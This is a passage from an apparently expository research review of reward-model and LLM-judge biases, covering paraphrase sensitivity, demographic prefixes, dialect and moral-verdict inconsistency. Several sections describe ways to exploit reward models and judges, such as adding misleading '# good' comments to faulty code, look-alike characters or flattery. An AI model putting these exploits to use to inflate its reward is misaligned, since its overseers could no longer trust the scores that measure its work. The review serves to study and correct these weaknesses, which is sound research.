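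The reward model may score specific detail highly because it is usually a sign of an informative answer. The model can't look anything up, so it may be unable to distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. This doesn't justify scoring invented detail highly, because few features of an answer are more relevant than whether it is true.

A few of the candidates are more debatable. One was a suggestion, added to replies about conspiracy theories, to speak to a mental health professional if the topic causes distress. In one example, the user wanted confirmation that the rapper Tupac Shakur is alive and hiding in Cuba. The suggestion seems out of place there, but it could be the most useful sentence in the reply for a user who was frightened.

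### What the search can miss

To see what the search would miss, the researchers planted biases of their own. They chose three features that a program can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure", using section headings, and using lists. They then made two versions of one ordinary reward model's scores. The first stood in for the biased reward model and added a bonus to any answer with the feature. The second stood in for the judge and subtracted the same amount from those answers. They added random noise to both versions to represent everything else that affects a score.

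The language model in step 2 could still propose the planted feature when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The feature's frequency mattered more than the noise. The search did best when many of the sampled answers had the feature and many lacked it, and poorly when nearly all or nearly none had it. With only ten trials per setting, the exact rates are uncertain. The test also covers only the first proposals, not the later rounds, which matter for rare features. For example, none of the original answers contained triple spaces, so only repeated variation could have led the search to them.

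However, a planted bias can't reveal which biases the real judge misses. The search reports a feature only if it raises the reward and the judge tends to prefer responses without it. Suppose flattery raises the reward by 0.8 and the judge also prefers the flattering version 80% of the time. Then $J(A)$ is 0.8, the search discards flattery, and the result looks the same as if the reward model had no such bias.

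The worry is realistic because the three language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges preferred flattering responses in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Those judges are older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may do better. In fact, one of the 17 candidates was a form of flattery, telling a believer in a conspiracy theory that staying vigilant shows responsible scepticism. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy argue that the choice of judge matters little because people would also dislike the features on their list. This is a good reason to trust the list, but it isn't evidence about the features that the judge kept off it.

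### Testing explanations in both directions

RewardExplainer, a system by He and colleagues, starts from single comparisons instead of topics. It is given a prompt, two responses and which one the reward model scored higher, and it writes short explanations such as "provides a step-by-step explanation". It then tests each explanation by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.

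In the first stage of training, the explainer, a language model with 4 to 12 billion parameters, learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. In the second, it proposes several explanations for each new pair, and another language model carries out both edits. Explanations that pass in both directions are labelled as preferred and the rest as rejected. The explainer then learns from these preferences through direct preference optimisation, which doesn't require a separate reward model.

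He and colleagues tested three explainers on three reward models, with 300 new pairs for each. After the first stage, both edits moved the score as predicted for 25% to 40% of explanations. After the second stage, the range was 38% to 48%. For GPT-4o, which generated the original examples, it was 35% to 38%.

If each edit raised or lowered the score at random, both would go the predicted way about a quarter of the time. By that rough standard, the weakest explainers had learned almost nothing after the first stage, and even the best explanations after the second stage fail more often than they pass. Passing also doesn't prove that an explanation is right, because adding a feature tends to lengthen a response and removing it tends to shorten it. The editing model was told to keep the length about the same, but a reward model that gives longer responses higher scores could still make a wrong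 explanation pass in both directions.

The researchers used 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, to identify six features they suspected of earning undeserved reward: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details back, mentioning neighbouring topics, sounding decisive, and stating confidence as a number. A language model, GPT-5.5, helped decide which features to include, so the standard of relevance again came partly from a machine.

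The list mixes clear failures with defensible preferences. Changing "you can expect" to "you may anticipate" does not improve an answer. But repeating the user's details can show that the question was understood, and a neighbouring topic may be what the user should have asked about. In the example for numerical confidence, a user says that a model should reach about 70% accuracy, with a variation of about 2 points between runs, and asks what to expect. The plain answer is "around 70%". The edited answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the question. An answer that gave the 2-point variation would have deserved a higher score than the plain one. The feature "states the uncertainty in numbers" covers both the useful number and the invented one, so nobody can label it relevant or irrelevant without reading the answer.

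The researchers then used the suspected features to retrain the reward models. They left the preferred response in each training pair unchanged and had GPT-4o add a suspected feature to the rejected one, so that the feature no longer predicted the winner. As a control, they trained each reward model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test that pairs sound responses with ones that exploit reward models' weaknesses.

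| Reward model | Before | After ordinary data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Targeted data did best each time, but ordinary data produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. Targeting mattered more on a second test, JudgeBiasBench, where the first two models gained 7.8 and 5.5 points from targeted data and only 2.5 and 1.1 from ordinary data. The Skywork model gained less than a point from either. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test of judging ability, rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX and fell by 1.3 and 0.4 points for the other two.

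### The same search for language-model judges

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for biases in language models that act as judges. The method uses the judge's ability to explain its verdicts, which a reward model with a scalar head lacks. It starts with seven known biases. A larger language model, the teacher, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to exploit one of them. When the judge wrongly prefers the rewritten answer, it has to explain why, then expand on its explanation. The teacher reads these justifications and names any new bias it finds.

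Each new bias then has to pass a test on JudgeBench, where every pair has one objectively correct answer. The teacher rewrites all the wrong answers to exploit the bias. If the judge makes more mistakes than it did on the original pairs, the bias joins the list and the next round begins. The biases found this way include a preference for novel information and a preference for answers that match the wording of a source exactly.

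The search confirmed between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven open models, and the rewrites raised the average error rate by 6.9 percentage points. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, it rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The average rise was largest in maths, at 11.1 points, although the judges had originally made the fewest mistakes there. Larger judges had fewer confirmed biases, with the number falling from 48 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 19 for the largest. Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder version of JudgeBench, on which four out of five powerful models did no better than chance.

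BiasScope edits only the worse answer, whereas RewardExplainer edits both, so it is harder in BiasScope to separate the named bias from a general improvement in the writing. A model with 72 billion parameters may improve a weak answer in many ways at once when it rewrites it. BiasScope checked that longer responses and altered answers didn't explain the effect, but it counts any rise in the error rate as confirmation of a bias. Control edits would show how much of the rise comes from rewriting alone.

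BiasScope has the advantage of checking the judge against an answer key. The search of Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy relies on a judge that may share the bias, and RewardExplainer's edits show only which features change the score, not whether they should. If the judge in BiasScope picks a wrong solution after it has been rewritten in a more novel style, the judge has made a mistake, whatever anyone thinks of novelty. But this works only for questions that have an answer key, so it can't determine whether a bulleted list makes a letter of condolence worse.

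## Does the same situation get the same verdict when it is described differently?

If two texts report the same events, those events deserve the same verdict whichever text the model reads. The situation test checks directly whether the model gives the same verdict, so it comes closest to what philosophers mean by moral supervenience. By contrast, changing the length, lists or hedges in a response changes the response itself, and a reward model may be right to take its style into account.

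Suppose a model reads about a man who borrowed his sister's car, and it blames him for the quarrel that followed. Someone rewords the story, and the model now blames the sister. There are three possible explanations:

1. The rewording changed something relevant. "He kept the car until Monday" and "he didn't return the car until Monday" cover the same days, but "didn't return" suggests that he was late.
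2. The case was close to the threshold between two verdicts, so almost anything could tip it, including chance.
3. The model responds to the wording, and does so strongly enough to reverse verdicts that were not close.

These can overlap, because in a close case even a slight response to wording is enough to reverse the ranking. A reward model with a fixed scalar head also gives the same text the same score every time, so if a true paraphrase reverses its ranking, the wording had some effect. The size of that effect still has to be determined.

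A verdict may reverse because the model is inconsistent or because the new description changed something morally relevant, and counting reversals doesn't distinguish the two. To detect a relevant change, a tester can ask readers who don't know the model's verdicts to compare the two descriptions or judge each one themselves. A tester can also use edits too slight to affect the meaning, such as extra spaces.

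The tester can check whether a case was close by looking at the reward margin or by running the same text through a chat model many times. Suppose the model blames the brother in 55 of 100 runs before the edit and 45 of 100 after it. The majority verdict has reversed, but the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could explain it. If the count instead falls from 95 to 20, the case was not close and the edit had a large effect.

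### Reworded inputs for reward models

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to RewardBench, which pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. Some transformations follow fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate noise from ordinary use, including typos, paraphrases by a language model, and look-alike characters from other alphabets. The rest target code, maths and safety prompts.

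They mainly compared rankings instead of scores. Stray quotation marks might justify a slightly lower score, but adding them to both responses shouldn't change which one is better.

They tested seven reward models with scalar heads and three language-model judges, all near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. The table shows how often three of the ten ranked the better response higher, before and after six of the changes. The starting figures vary because each change applies to a different part of the benchmark.

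| Change | Skywork-Llama-8B (v0.2) | InternLM2-20B | Skywork-Critic-70B (a judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 93% → 92% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike characters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Maths answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
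| Misleading comments in code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

Replacing letters with look-alike characters changes nothing relevant, because a human reader sees the same text. But accuracy close to 50% may only mean that the models could no longer recognize the words. Accuracy far below 50% is more informative, since random guessing would still be right about half the time.

Wu and colleagues added "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the faulty one, and the Skywork reward model scored the faulty program higher in 78% of pairs. When both programs had "# bad" after every line, its accuracy stayed at 93%. Pointless comments make a program uglier, which might justify a slightly lower score, but they don't make a correct program worse than one that gives wrong results.

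In the benchmark's maths problems, the right solution always had its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always had it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping these formats lowered the scores of right solutions and raised those of wrong ones. These raw scores are comparable because the prompts had not changed. InternLM2-20B was unaffected, so a reward model need not depend on the format.

The results for paraphrases are harder to interpret. A language model may improve a poor response or drop a detail from a good one, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the meaning stays the same. In one of their examples, converting a text to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", and a lower score for that answer would be fair. The accuracy figures also give close pairs the same weight as clear ones. Some of the 16-point fall for the Skywork model may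 therefore come from close pairs or from changes that should affect the score.

On the other hand, a fall in accuracy can understate how many rankings reversed, because some reversals correct a mistake. Appending strings such as "and true is true" raised the accuracy of another model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, from 71% to 83%. At least 12% of its rankings must have reversed because of words that add no information. This counts as an improvement on an accuracy benchmark, but the model fails the situation test.

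Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For a response $y$ with a rating $s$ and a paraphrase $\tilde y$, training minimised the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2, \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

The first term pulls the score towards the rating, and the second penalises any gap between the scores of the response and its paraphrase. The average fall in accuracy across all the transformations shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9 on ordinary chat prompts, and from 20.7 to 15.8 on prompts about code and maths. Most of these transformations were not paraphrases, so the training carried over to changes that the model had not been trained on. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples helped less, and accuracy on chat prompts still fell by an average of 12.2 points.

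However, the new model was less accurate than the standard one on the unedited pairs, by 1.7 to 5.7 points depending on the type of prompt. On safety prompts, it was less accurate even after the transformations (73.1% against 75.3%), although it was more consistent. On the hardest chat prompts, paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy by 6.4 points, almost as much as the standard model's 6.6, possibly because the responses in those pairs differ so subtly that a paraphrase can remove the difference.

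When Wu and colleagues used the new model to pick the best of 64 responses, its choices beat the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B judged the comparisons and had also written the paraphrases.

### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

Inconsistency was a problem for Delphi, an early moral-judgement model. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements, and it gave the right verdict on 92.8% of new examples. They included variants such as "eating pizza" and "ate pizza" to make it less sensitive to phrasing, but still acknowledged "pervasive biases and inconsistencies". Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, replied that averaging the judgements of people who disagree cannot produce a coherent ethics, and that short snippets leave out context that moral judgement needs. According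 to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. Those verdicts are strange but not inconsistent, because the different sums make them different situations.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests general chat models and separates the description from the situation more carefully. It uses 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all released in 2024 or early 2025, judged each dilemma. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, edited every dilemma in 11 ways,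 and the four models gave 129,156 further verdicts on the edited versions.

| Edit | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Change a trivial detail | 6.9% |
| Remove an inessential sentence | 7.9% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| Add a sentence that favours or blames the narrator (six kinds) | 9.1% to 12.1% |
| Retell in the first person, without references to the forum | 21.3% |
| Retell in the third person | 27.3% |

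A "reversal" here is any change among the five verdicts. In 58% of cases it changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

To measure noise, the researchers asked each model about each unedited dilemma three times. At least one verdict differed for 3.9% of dilemmas with GPT-4.1 and 13.4% with DeepSeek V3, and the average was 8.3%. The three small edits at the top of the table reversed 7.5% of verdicts on average, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of these edits is largely within the noise.

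This comparison makes the small edits look more harmless than they are. The noise figure includes a dilemma if any of three runs disagrees, while the reversal figure compares one new run with the majority of three. Suppose a model wavers between two verdicts and gives the rarer one with probability $q$. Three runs then fail to agree with probability $3q(1-q)$. When $q$ is small, this is roughly $3q$, while a single new run differs from the majority with probability of only about $q$. The ratio of the second probability to the first rises from one third to two thirds as $q$ rises to one half. The comparable noise is therefore between one third and two thirds of the published figure, or about 3% to 6% on average. The small edits reversed 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, which is above its comparable noise of 1.3% to 2.6%. For DeepSeek V3, noise could still explain all the reversals.

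Some of the remaining reversals may be justified. In a dilemma about body image, the editing model removed an "inessential" sentence that gave the narrator's height, age and weight. Two people checked 100 edited dilemmas and agreed that all kept the central conflict. But one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8, and they agreed no better than chance about which ones. Other reversals are hard to defend. In one dilemma, adding a sentence about unusually warm weather changed the verdict of at least three of the four models.

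Many of the reversed cases were also close. The researchers put 200 dilemmas to each model 15 times and measured how evenly its verdicts were spread, using normalised entropy:

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of runs that ended in verdict $k$. If all 15 runs agree, $NE$ is 0, and a split of 10 to 5 gives about 0.40. The predicted reversal rate was between 15% and 25% for dilemmas with an $NE$ of 0.05, and between 35% and 55% for those with an $NE$ of 0.4. The small edits also moved verdicts about equally in opposite directions, as one would expect if they mostly tipped close cases.

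### Retelling the story

The retellings reversed far more verdicts than noise can explain, and they consistently moved blame from one party towards everyone or no one. Part of this apparently strong response to wording may come from the questions, which also differed between versions. In the original prompt, the question was whether the writer was "the asshole", with the forum's own labels offered as answers. In the third-person prompt, it was whether "the main person" was at fault.

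Such differences can matter a lot. In a separate test, the researchers left the dilemmas unchanged and varied only the instructions. Asking for the explanation before the verdict reversed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task, reversed 22.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 24.3% average for retellings, because they come from 100 dilemmas with equal numbers of each of four verdicts, which overrepresents the less stable verdicts. But they show that changing how the question is asked can by itself reverse many verdicts, so the study can't determine how much of the 24.3% comes from the retelling. Using the same neutral question and labels for every version would settle this.

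A retelling may also change something relevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that it can affect how clearly someone's intentions come across or how close the people seem to be.

The sentences that favour or blame the narrator can also add evidence about the narrator's conduct. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" does this, so a new verdict may be correct. In another dilemma, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. The edit replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. What he did to her stayed the same, so a verdict on that act should not have changed. If the verdict is about him as a person, his lack of doubt might reasonably count against him. The tester has to specify whether the model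 is judging the act or the person before counting the reversal as an error.

### Consistency within one ethical theory

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz and colleagues tested models on one moral theory at a time, so that a reversal could not be defended as a switch to a different, equally respectable theory. They wrote four scenarios, such as lying to a mother with dementia about her husband's death, or dividing a library budget between busy and small branches. Each scenario had nine prompts, three each in the spirit of duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Three models, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, each answered all 36 prompts, which gave 108 pairs of answers to check for contradictions.

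The 78% maximum comes from the scenario about the mother with dementia, where 7 of the 9 pairs were contradictory under duty-based ethics. Over the whole study, the figures add up to 19 contradictions, or about 18% of pairs. Of these, 9 were under duty-based ethics, 7 under utilitarianism and 3 under virtue ethics.

Even this lower figure doesn't measure the rate of failure on the situation test, because the prompts in a set don't always ask about the same act. One duty-based prompt describes lying to the mother as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, then asks whether this is morally correct. Another describes *telling* her the truth as rigid adherence to a rule and asks the same question, so a judge could answer no to both without being inconsistent.

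Some of the contradictions are less serious than they sound. In one pair, Llama-3.1-8B first wrote that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, then that it depends on weighing honesty against the harm to the mother. The researchers counted this as a conflict because one statement describes what the choice depends on and the other implies an obligation to weigh considerations, but most readers would probably find the two compatible. The conflict is clearer in a pair about dismissing an employee, where one answer said dismissal might be the only right option at a company with strict rules and the other said it was crucial to explore alternatives first.

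Nobody repeated the same prompt to measure noise, so the design can't distinguish answers that changed because the case was close from answers that changed because of the wording. It does show that small models can give different reasons when a prompt stresses different considerations. To test supervenience, the prompts would have to ask the same question about the same act and differ only in phrasing.

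### From chat models to reward models

A chat model's verdicts are only indirect evidence about a reward model. They depend on the chat model's training text, its instructions and randomness in how it picks words, as well as on any reward model used to train it. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet reverses a verdict, the cause may be something other than a reward model. A chat model could also give steady verdicts even though the reward model used to train it was sensitive to phrasing.

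A direct test would give a reward model two descriptions of the same dilemma and have it score the same two responses under each. One response tells the narrator "you were at fault" and the other says "you were not at fault". Because the prompts differ, the tester would compare the gap between the two scores under each description, not the scores themselves. Suppose the first response leads by 1.2 points under the original description. If it leads by 1.1 under the new one, the wording hardly matters. If the lead instead goes from 0.1 to −0.1, the verdict has reversed, but the case was close. A change from 1.2 to −0.9 would be a large effect that reversed the verdict in a case that was not close. Readers would still have to confirm that both descriptions report the same events.

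## Do demographic cues and dialect change the reward?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a reward model prefers an answer when the writer claims to belong to a particular group. They gave the same answer the prefix "I am a woman.", the prefix "I am a man.", or no prefix. For race, the prefixes were "I am black.", "I am white." and "I am hispanic."

They trained the reward models themselves, mostly on comments from Reddit forums where people ask for advice. Of two comments on the same post, the one with more upvotes counted as better. Unlike the usual kind, these models take the prompt $x$ and both responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, as one text. The model prefers $y_1$, written $M(x,y_1,y_2)=1$, if the text scores higher with $y_1$ listed first than with $y_2$ listed first. Otherwise, $M(x,y_1,y_2)=0$.

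The win-rate deviation measures how often one prefix beats another when the answer is the same:

$$\omega(p_1,p_2) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(x_i,\; p_1{+}y_i,\; p_2{+}y_i) - \frac{1}{2}.$$

It is 0 if neither prefix has an advantage and 0.5 if $p_1$ always wins. It doesn't show how strong the preference is, because a margin of 0.01 in every pair would also give 0.5. The accuracy deviation helps with this. Let $\text{acc}(p_1,p_2)$ be the share of comparisons in which the model prefers the better answer when that answer has prefix $p_1$ and the worse one has $p_2$. Then

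$$\alpha(p_1,p_2) = \text{acc}(p_1,p_2) - \text{acc}(\text{none},\text{none}).$$

A large negative value means that the prefixes often outweigh the difference in quality.

A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal advice forum matched the upvotes 79% of the time when the answers had no prefixes. Given two copies of the same answer, it scored the copy with the "woman" prefix higher than the copy with no prefix in 98.8% of cases, and higher than the copy with the "man" prefix in 90.5%. The table shows the accuracy deviation in percentage points.

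| Prefix on the better answer | Worse answer: none | Worse answer: "man" | Worse answer: "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −3.66 | −17.96 |
| "I am a man." | +1.62 | −0.37 | −9.16 |
| "I am a woman." | +8.95 | +5.81 | −0.10 |

When only the worse answer had the "woman" prefix, accuracy fell to about 61%, so at least 18% of the rankings must have reversed. When both answers had the same prefix, accuracy hardly changed, so the prefixes did not stop the model from separating good answers from bad ones. Adding "I am black." to only the worse answer had a similar effect and lowered accuracy by 15.18 points.

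Reward models built on six other base models, with 350 million to 13 billion parameters, also responded to the prefixes. Across all seven, the average absolute deviation in accuracy ranged from 4 to 14 points for gender and from 2 to 13 for race. Accuracy moved slightly more for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 than for the 7-billion one, although Kumar and colleagues suggest that larger models resist the bias better. On a human resources forum, the 7-billion model's accuracy fell to 47%, worse than guessing, when the better answer had the "man" prefix and the worse one had the "woman" prefix.

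The direction of the preference depended on the data. Models trained on Reddit comments generally scored "woman" above "man" and "black" above "white", and they scored answers with no prefix lowest. Kumar and colleagues also used data from the AI company Anthropic, in which language models had written the responses. Models trained on that data scored answers with no prefix highest and tended to score "white" above "black". These results therefore don't show that reward models in general favour women or disfavour white people.

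Kumar and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the preference data. Before training on that data, the base models had different preferences between the prefixes, and afterwards they had similar ones. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that the base model contributes too. Reward models built on Llama and on Gemma initially preferred different kinds of value words, and these differences faded during training. The two findings are compatible, since enough preference data could override what a reward model inherits. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found biases concerning certain identity groups in ten reward models and proposes that training for harmlessness may have produced them unintentionally.

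To correct the bias, Kumar and colleagues made three copies of every training comparison, added randomly chosen prefixes to the answers, and kept the original label, so that the prefixes no longer helped predict the winner. The retrained Llama 2 7B model's accuracy depended much less on the prefixes, and its win rates between "woman" and "man" were close to 50%, although it now clearly preferred answers with no prefix. Its ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. Training on the race prefixes also reduced the effect of the gender prefixes, but less than training on the gender prefixes did.

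### Is the prefix really irrelevant?

The repair assumes that a prefix never changes which answer people would prefer. Both measures rest on the same relevance judgement, which is open to challenge because the prefix is part of the answer. When someone on Reddit asks how to report harassment by a manager, an answer that begins "I am a woman" may show that the advice comes from experience. The same sentence is false when an AI system writes it, and including it makes the answer worse.

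This objection applies most strongly to comparisons with the plain answer, including the one with the 17.96-point fall. Part of that fall may come from a general preference for comments in which people describe themselves. Comparing "woman" with "man" is fairer because both answers then contain the same kind of personal claim. Accuracy still fell by 9.16 points when the worse answer had the "woman" prefix and the better one had the "man" prefix. It is hard to see how the answer writer's sex could justify that fall across a whole forum of legal questions, even if it matters in a few of them.

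The prefixes are also unlike real use, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. They call the prefixes a diagnostic tool and point out that a deployed system could get similar information from a user profile or an earlier message. But *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that highly explicit cues about a user produced stronger bias in language models than implicit ones. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same group led to different average outcomes. If reward models behave similarly, the size of the effect from these explicit prefixes is a poor guide to the effect of a name or a passing mention of a husband.

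In this experiment, the score therefore depends on the stated identity of the answer's author. Nobody trained a policy on these rewards or measured how it treated its users, so any effect on people is untested.

### The same answer for a different user

A cleaner test keeps the response fixed and changes only the description of the person in the prompt. Demir and colleagues did this with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B in the audit described earlier. They used 16 responses to each prompt and included only the prompt pairs for which their labelling policy required the same answer.

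The average gap was 0.243 points in favour of the "white" prompt and 0.236 points in favour of the male prompt. The white prompt scored higher in 69% of comparisons and the male prompt in 74%. Some differences went the other way and partly cancelled out in these averages, so the mean absolute differences were larger, at 0.508 for race and 0.437 for gender. A control swap, such as "left-handed" for "right-handed", would show how much of the effect is specific to race and gender.

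Since these raw gaps may only reflect the prompts' constants, the more important result is that the gap depended on which prompt the response was written for. Let $k$ be the part of the gap that every response shares and $t$ the bonus that a response gets under its own prompt. For race,

$$k + t = 0.331 \ \text{(written for the white prompt)}, \qquad k - t = 0.153 \ \text{(written for the black prompt)},$$

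so $k \approx 0.24$ and $t \approx 0.09$. For gender, the two gaps were 0.379 and 0.088, so $k \approx 0.23$ and $t \approx 0.15$.

Suppose answer A was written for a man and answer B for a woman, and both score 3.0 under the female prompt. Under the male prompt, A would score 3.379 and B 3.088 if they followed the averages. GRPO subtracts the average score for each prompt, which removes the part of the gap shared by both answers but keeps A's lead of 0.291. In the ideal solution with $\beta = 0.1$, this lead multiplies the odds of A over B by about 18 when the user is a man, while the odds stay the same when the user is a woman. The bonus therefore rewards the policy for answering men and women differently, even though the raw gap of 0.236 is irrelevant to this kind of training.

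The raw gap could still matter if developers compared scores across prompts. For example, if they kept only conversations scoring above 5.0 as training data, they would discard more conversations with black users.

The cause of the bonus is uncertain. For race, the program that filtered the responses checked only for the words "black" and "white". A response that recommended an "African American" savings club would have passed the filter, and its higher score under the "black" prompt might reflect that phrase. Even so, the labelling policy classes such tailoring as unnecessary for these prompts. It rests on the substantive judgement that race and gender don't matter in positively framed requests unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and a language model applied the policy to each pair. Someone who thinks a black saver benefits from hearing about black-led financial institutions would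 reject the label and would not regard the bonus as an error.

Demir and colleagues also found an effect on a policy's behaviour, beyond the reward scores. When they trained a small model on this reward with ordinary GRPO, its responses to the two versions of a prompt grew more different, and the reward model's preference for each group's own responses became stronger. Language models rated the responses, so it is unknown whether users would have noticed the difference or been worse off.

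### When different groups ask different questions

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, object to swap tests in general. Such tests assume that different groups ask the same questions and that people state their identity, but groups often ask different questions and people rarely state their identity. This is a fair criticism of prompts such as "I'm a white person. How do I achieve a long term savings goal?", which appears in Demir and colleagues' data.

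Song and colleagues instead compared average scores for groups with different prompts. The groups were eight academic disciplines, from physics to quantitative finance. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for its abstract, and the response was the real abstract. They assumed that the experts' abstracts were equally good in every discipline, so a fair reward model would give each discipline the same average score. But for each of the eight reward models, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines had significantly different averages.

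This method avoids artificial prompts but runs into the problem of constants. Physicists' and economists' titles are different prompts, so their average scores could differ without any difference in how the model ranks abstracts. Song and colleagues' summary measure has a related problem because it divides the largest gap between disciplines by the average score, which depends on where the scale's zero is. For one model, the result was −112%. Adding a deliberately flawed abstract for each title would help, because the tester could then compare how strongly the model preferred the good abstract in each discipline.

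### African American Language

Dialect can reveal a user's background without any statement about it, which avoids part of Song and colleagues' objection. It also allows a version of the situation test, because the same request can be written in two dialects.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, with what they call White Mainstream English, often known as standard American English. They started from 1,843 examples in RewardBench, leaving out programming questions because translation could break the code. To translate these into African American Language, one program applied ten grammar rules, such as dropping "is" in some sentences, and another applied ten rules that changed spellings to reflect pronunciation. Speakers of African American Language had checked both sets of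 rules. They rated the second program's texts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated examples, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, the user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model preferred the refusal when the request was in White Mainstream English, but preferred the response that gave the number when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

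Mire and colleagues assume that if one response is better than another, it is still better after the prompt and both responses have changed dialect. This relevance judgement is easy to defend. The measure is a ranking within each prompt, so the constants don't affect it. It is less clear that the dialect itself caused the loss. The rules also produced spellings such as "uploat", and ordinary typos lowered the scores of three leading models by between 2 and 6 points in the reWordBench tests. Unfamiliar spelling may therefore account for some of the 4 points.

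Evidence from language models suggests that spelling is not the whole explanation. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), Elle gave language models reasoning problems in standard English and in African American Vernacular English, another name for the dialect. The models' accuracy was 3.09 points lower on the dialect versions. Scrambling letters or translating the problems into other languages lowered it by only 0.04 to 1.23 points. No one has yet tried the same control on reward models' rankings.

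Mire and colleagues also compared the reward models' scores for White Mainstream English and African American Language. On the machine-translated texts, all 17 models scored White Mainstream English higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The researchers then tested 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them tweets paired with a rewrite in White Mainstream English. On these, six models scored White Mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. The human-written texts had no prompts and looked little like chatbot responses, so they may not show how the models behave in normal use. But the result weakens any claim that reward models always score African American Language lower.

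The preference was more consistent when the user's dialect stayed fixed and only the reply's dialect changed. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, every model gave a higher average score to replies in White Mainstream English. Training on these rewards would push a policy towards answering in White Mainstream English whichever dialect the user writes in. Language models already seem to have this tendency. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested preferred standard English continuations of text in the dialect.

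Whether this is a fault depends on whether users care which dialect a reply uses. If they don't, a reward model has no reason to prefer one dialect when both replies give the same advice. For some users, dialect does matter. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The lower accuracy is better evidence of a defect, because no user benefits when the reward model picks a worse answer. Both results concern scores, and Mire and colleagues did not measure how models trained on those scores affected users.

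Elle's later test of ten reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, had less uniform results. Each model scored the same correct answer to a problem in the two dialects. The average gap in score was statistically significant for eight of the ten, but its direction depended on the task. Averaged over the models, the standard version scored 0.43 points higher on algorithm problems, while the dialect version scored 0.08 higher on logic and 0.14 higher on planning. The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

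Elle describes this as an incoherent dialect bias, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because only the prompt changes, so the gap may again consist of constants that depend only on the prompt. Also scoring a wrong answer to each problem would show whether the dialect affects the preference for the right one. Elle also scored single words as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored 0.55 points higher on average than words found only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate". Here the prompt is fixed, but the words differ in meaning, so they are not matched pairs.

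### Reward models for images

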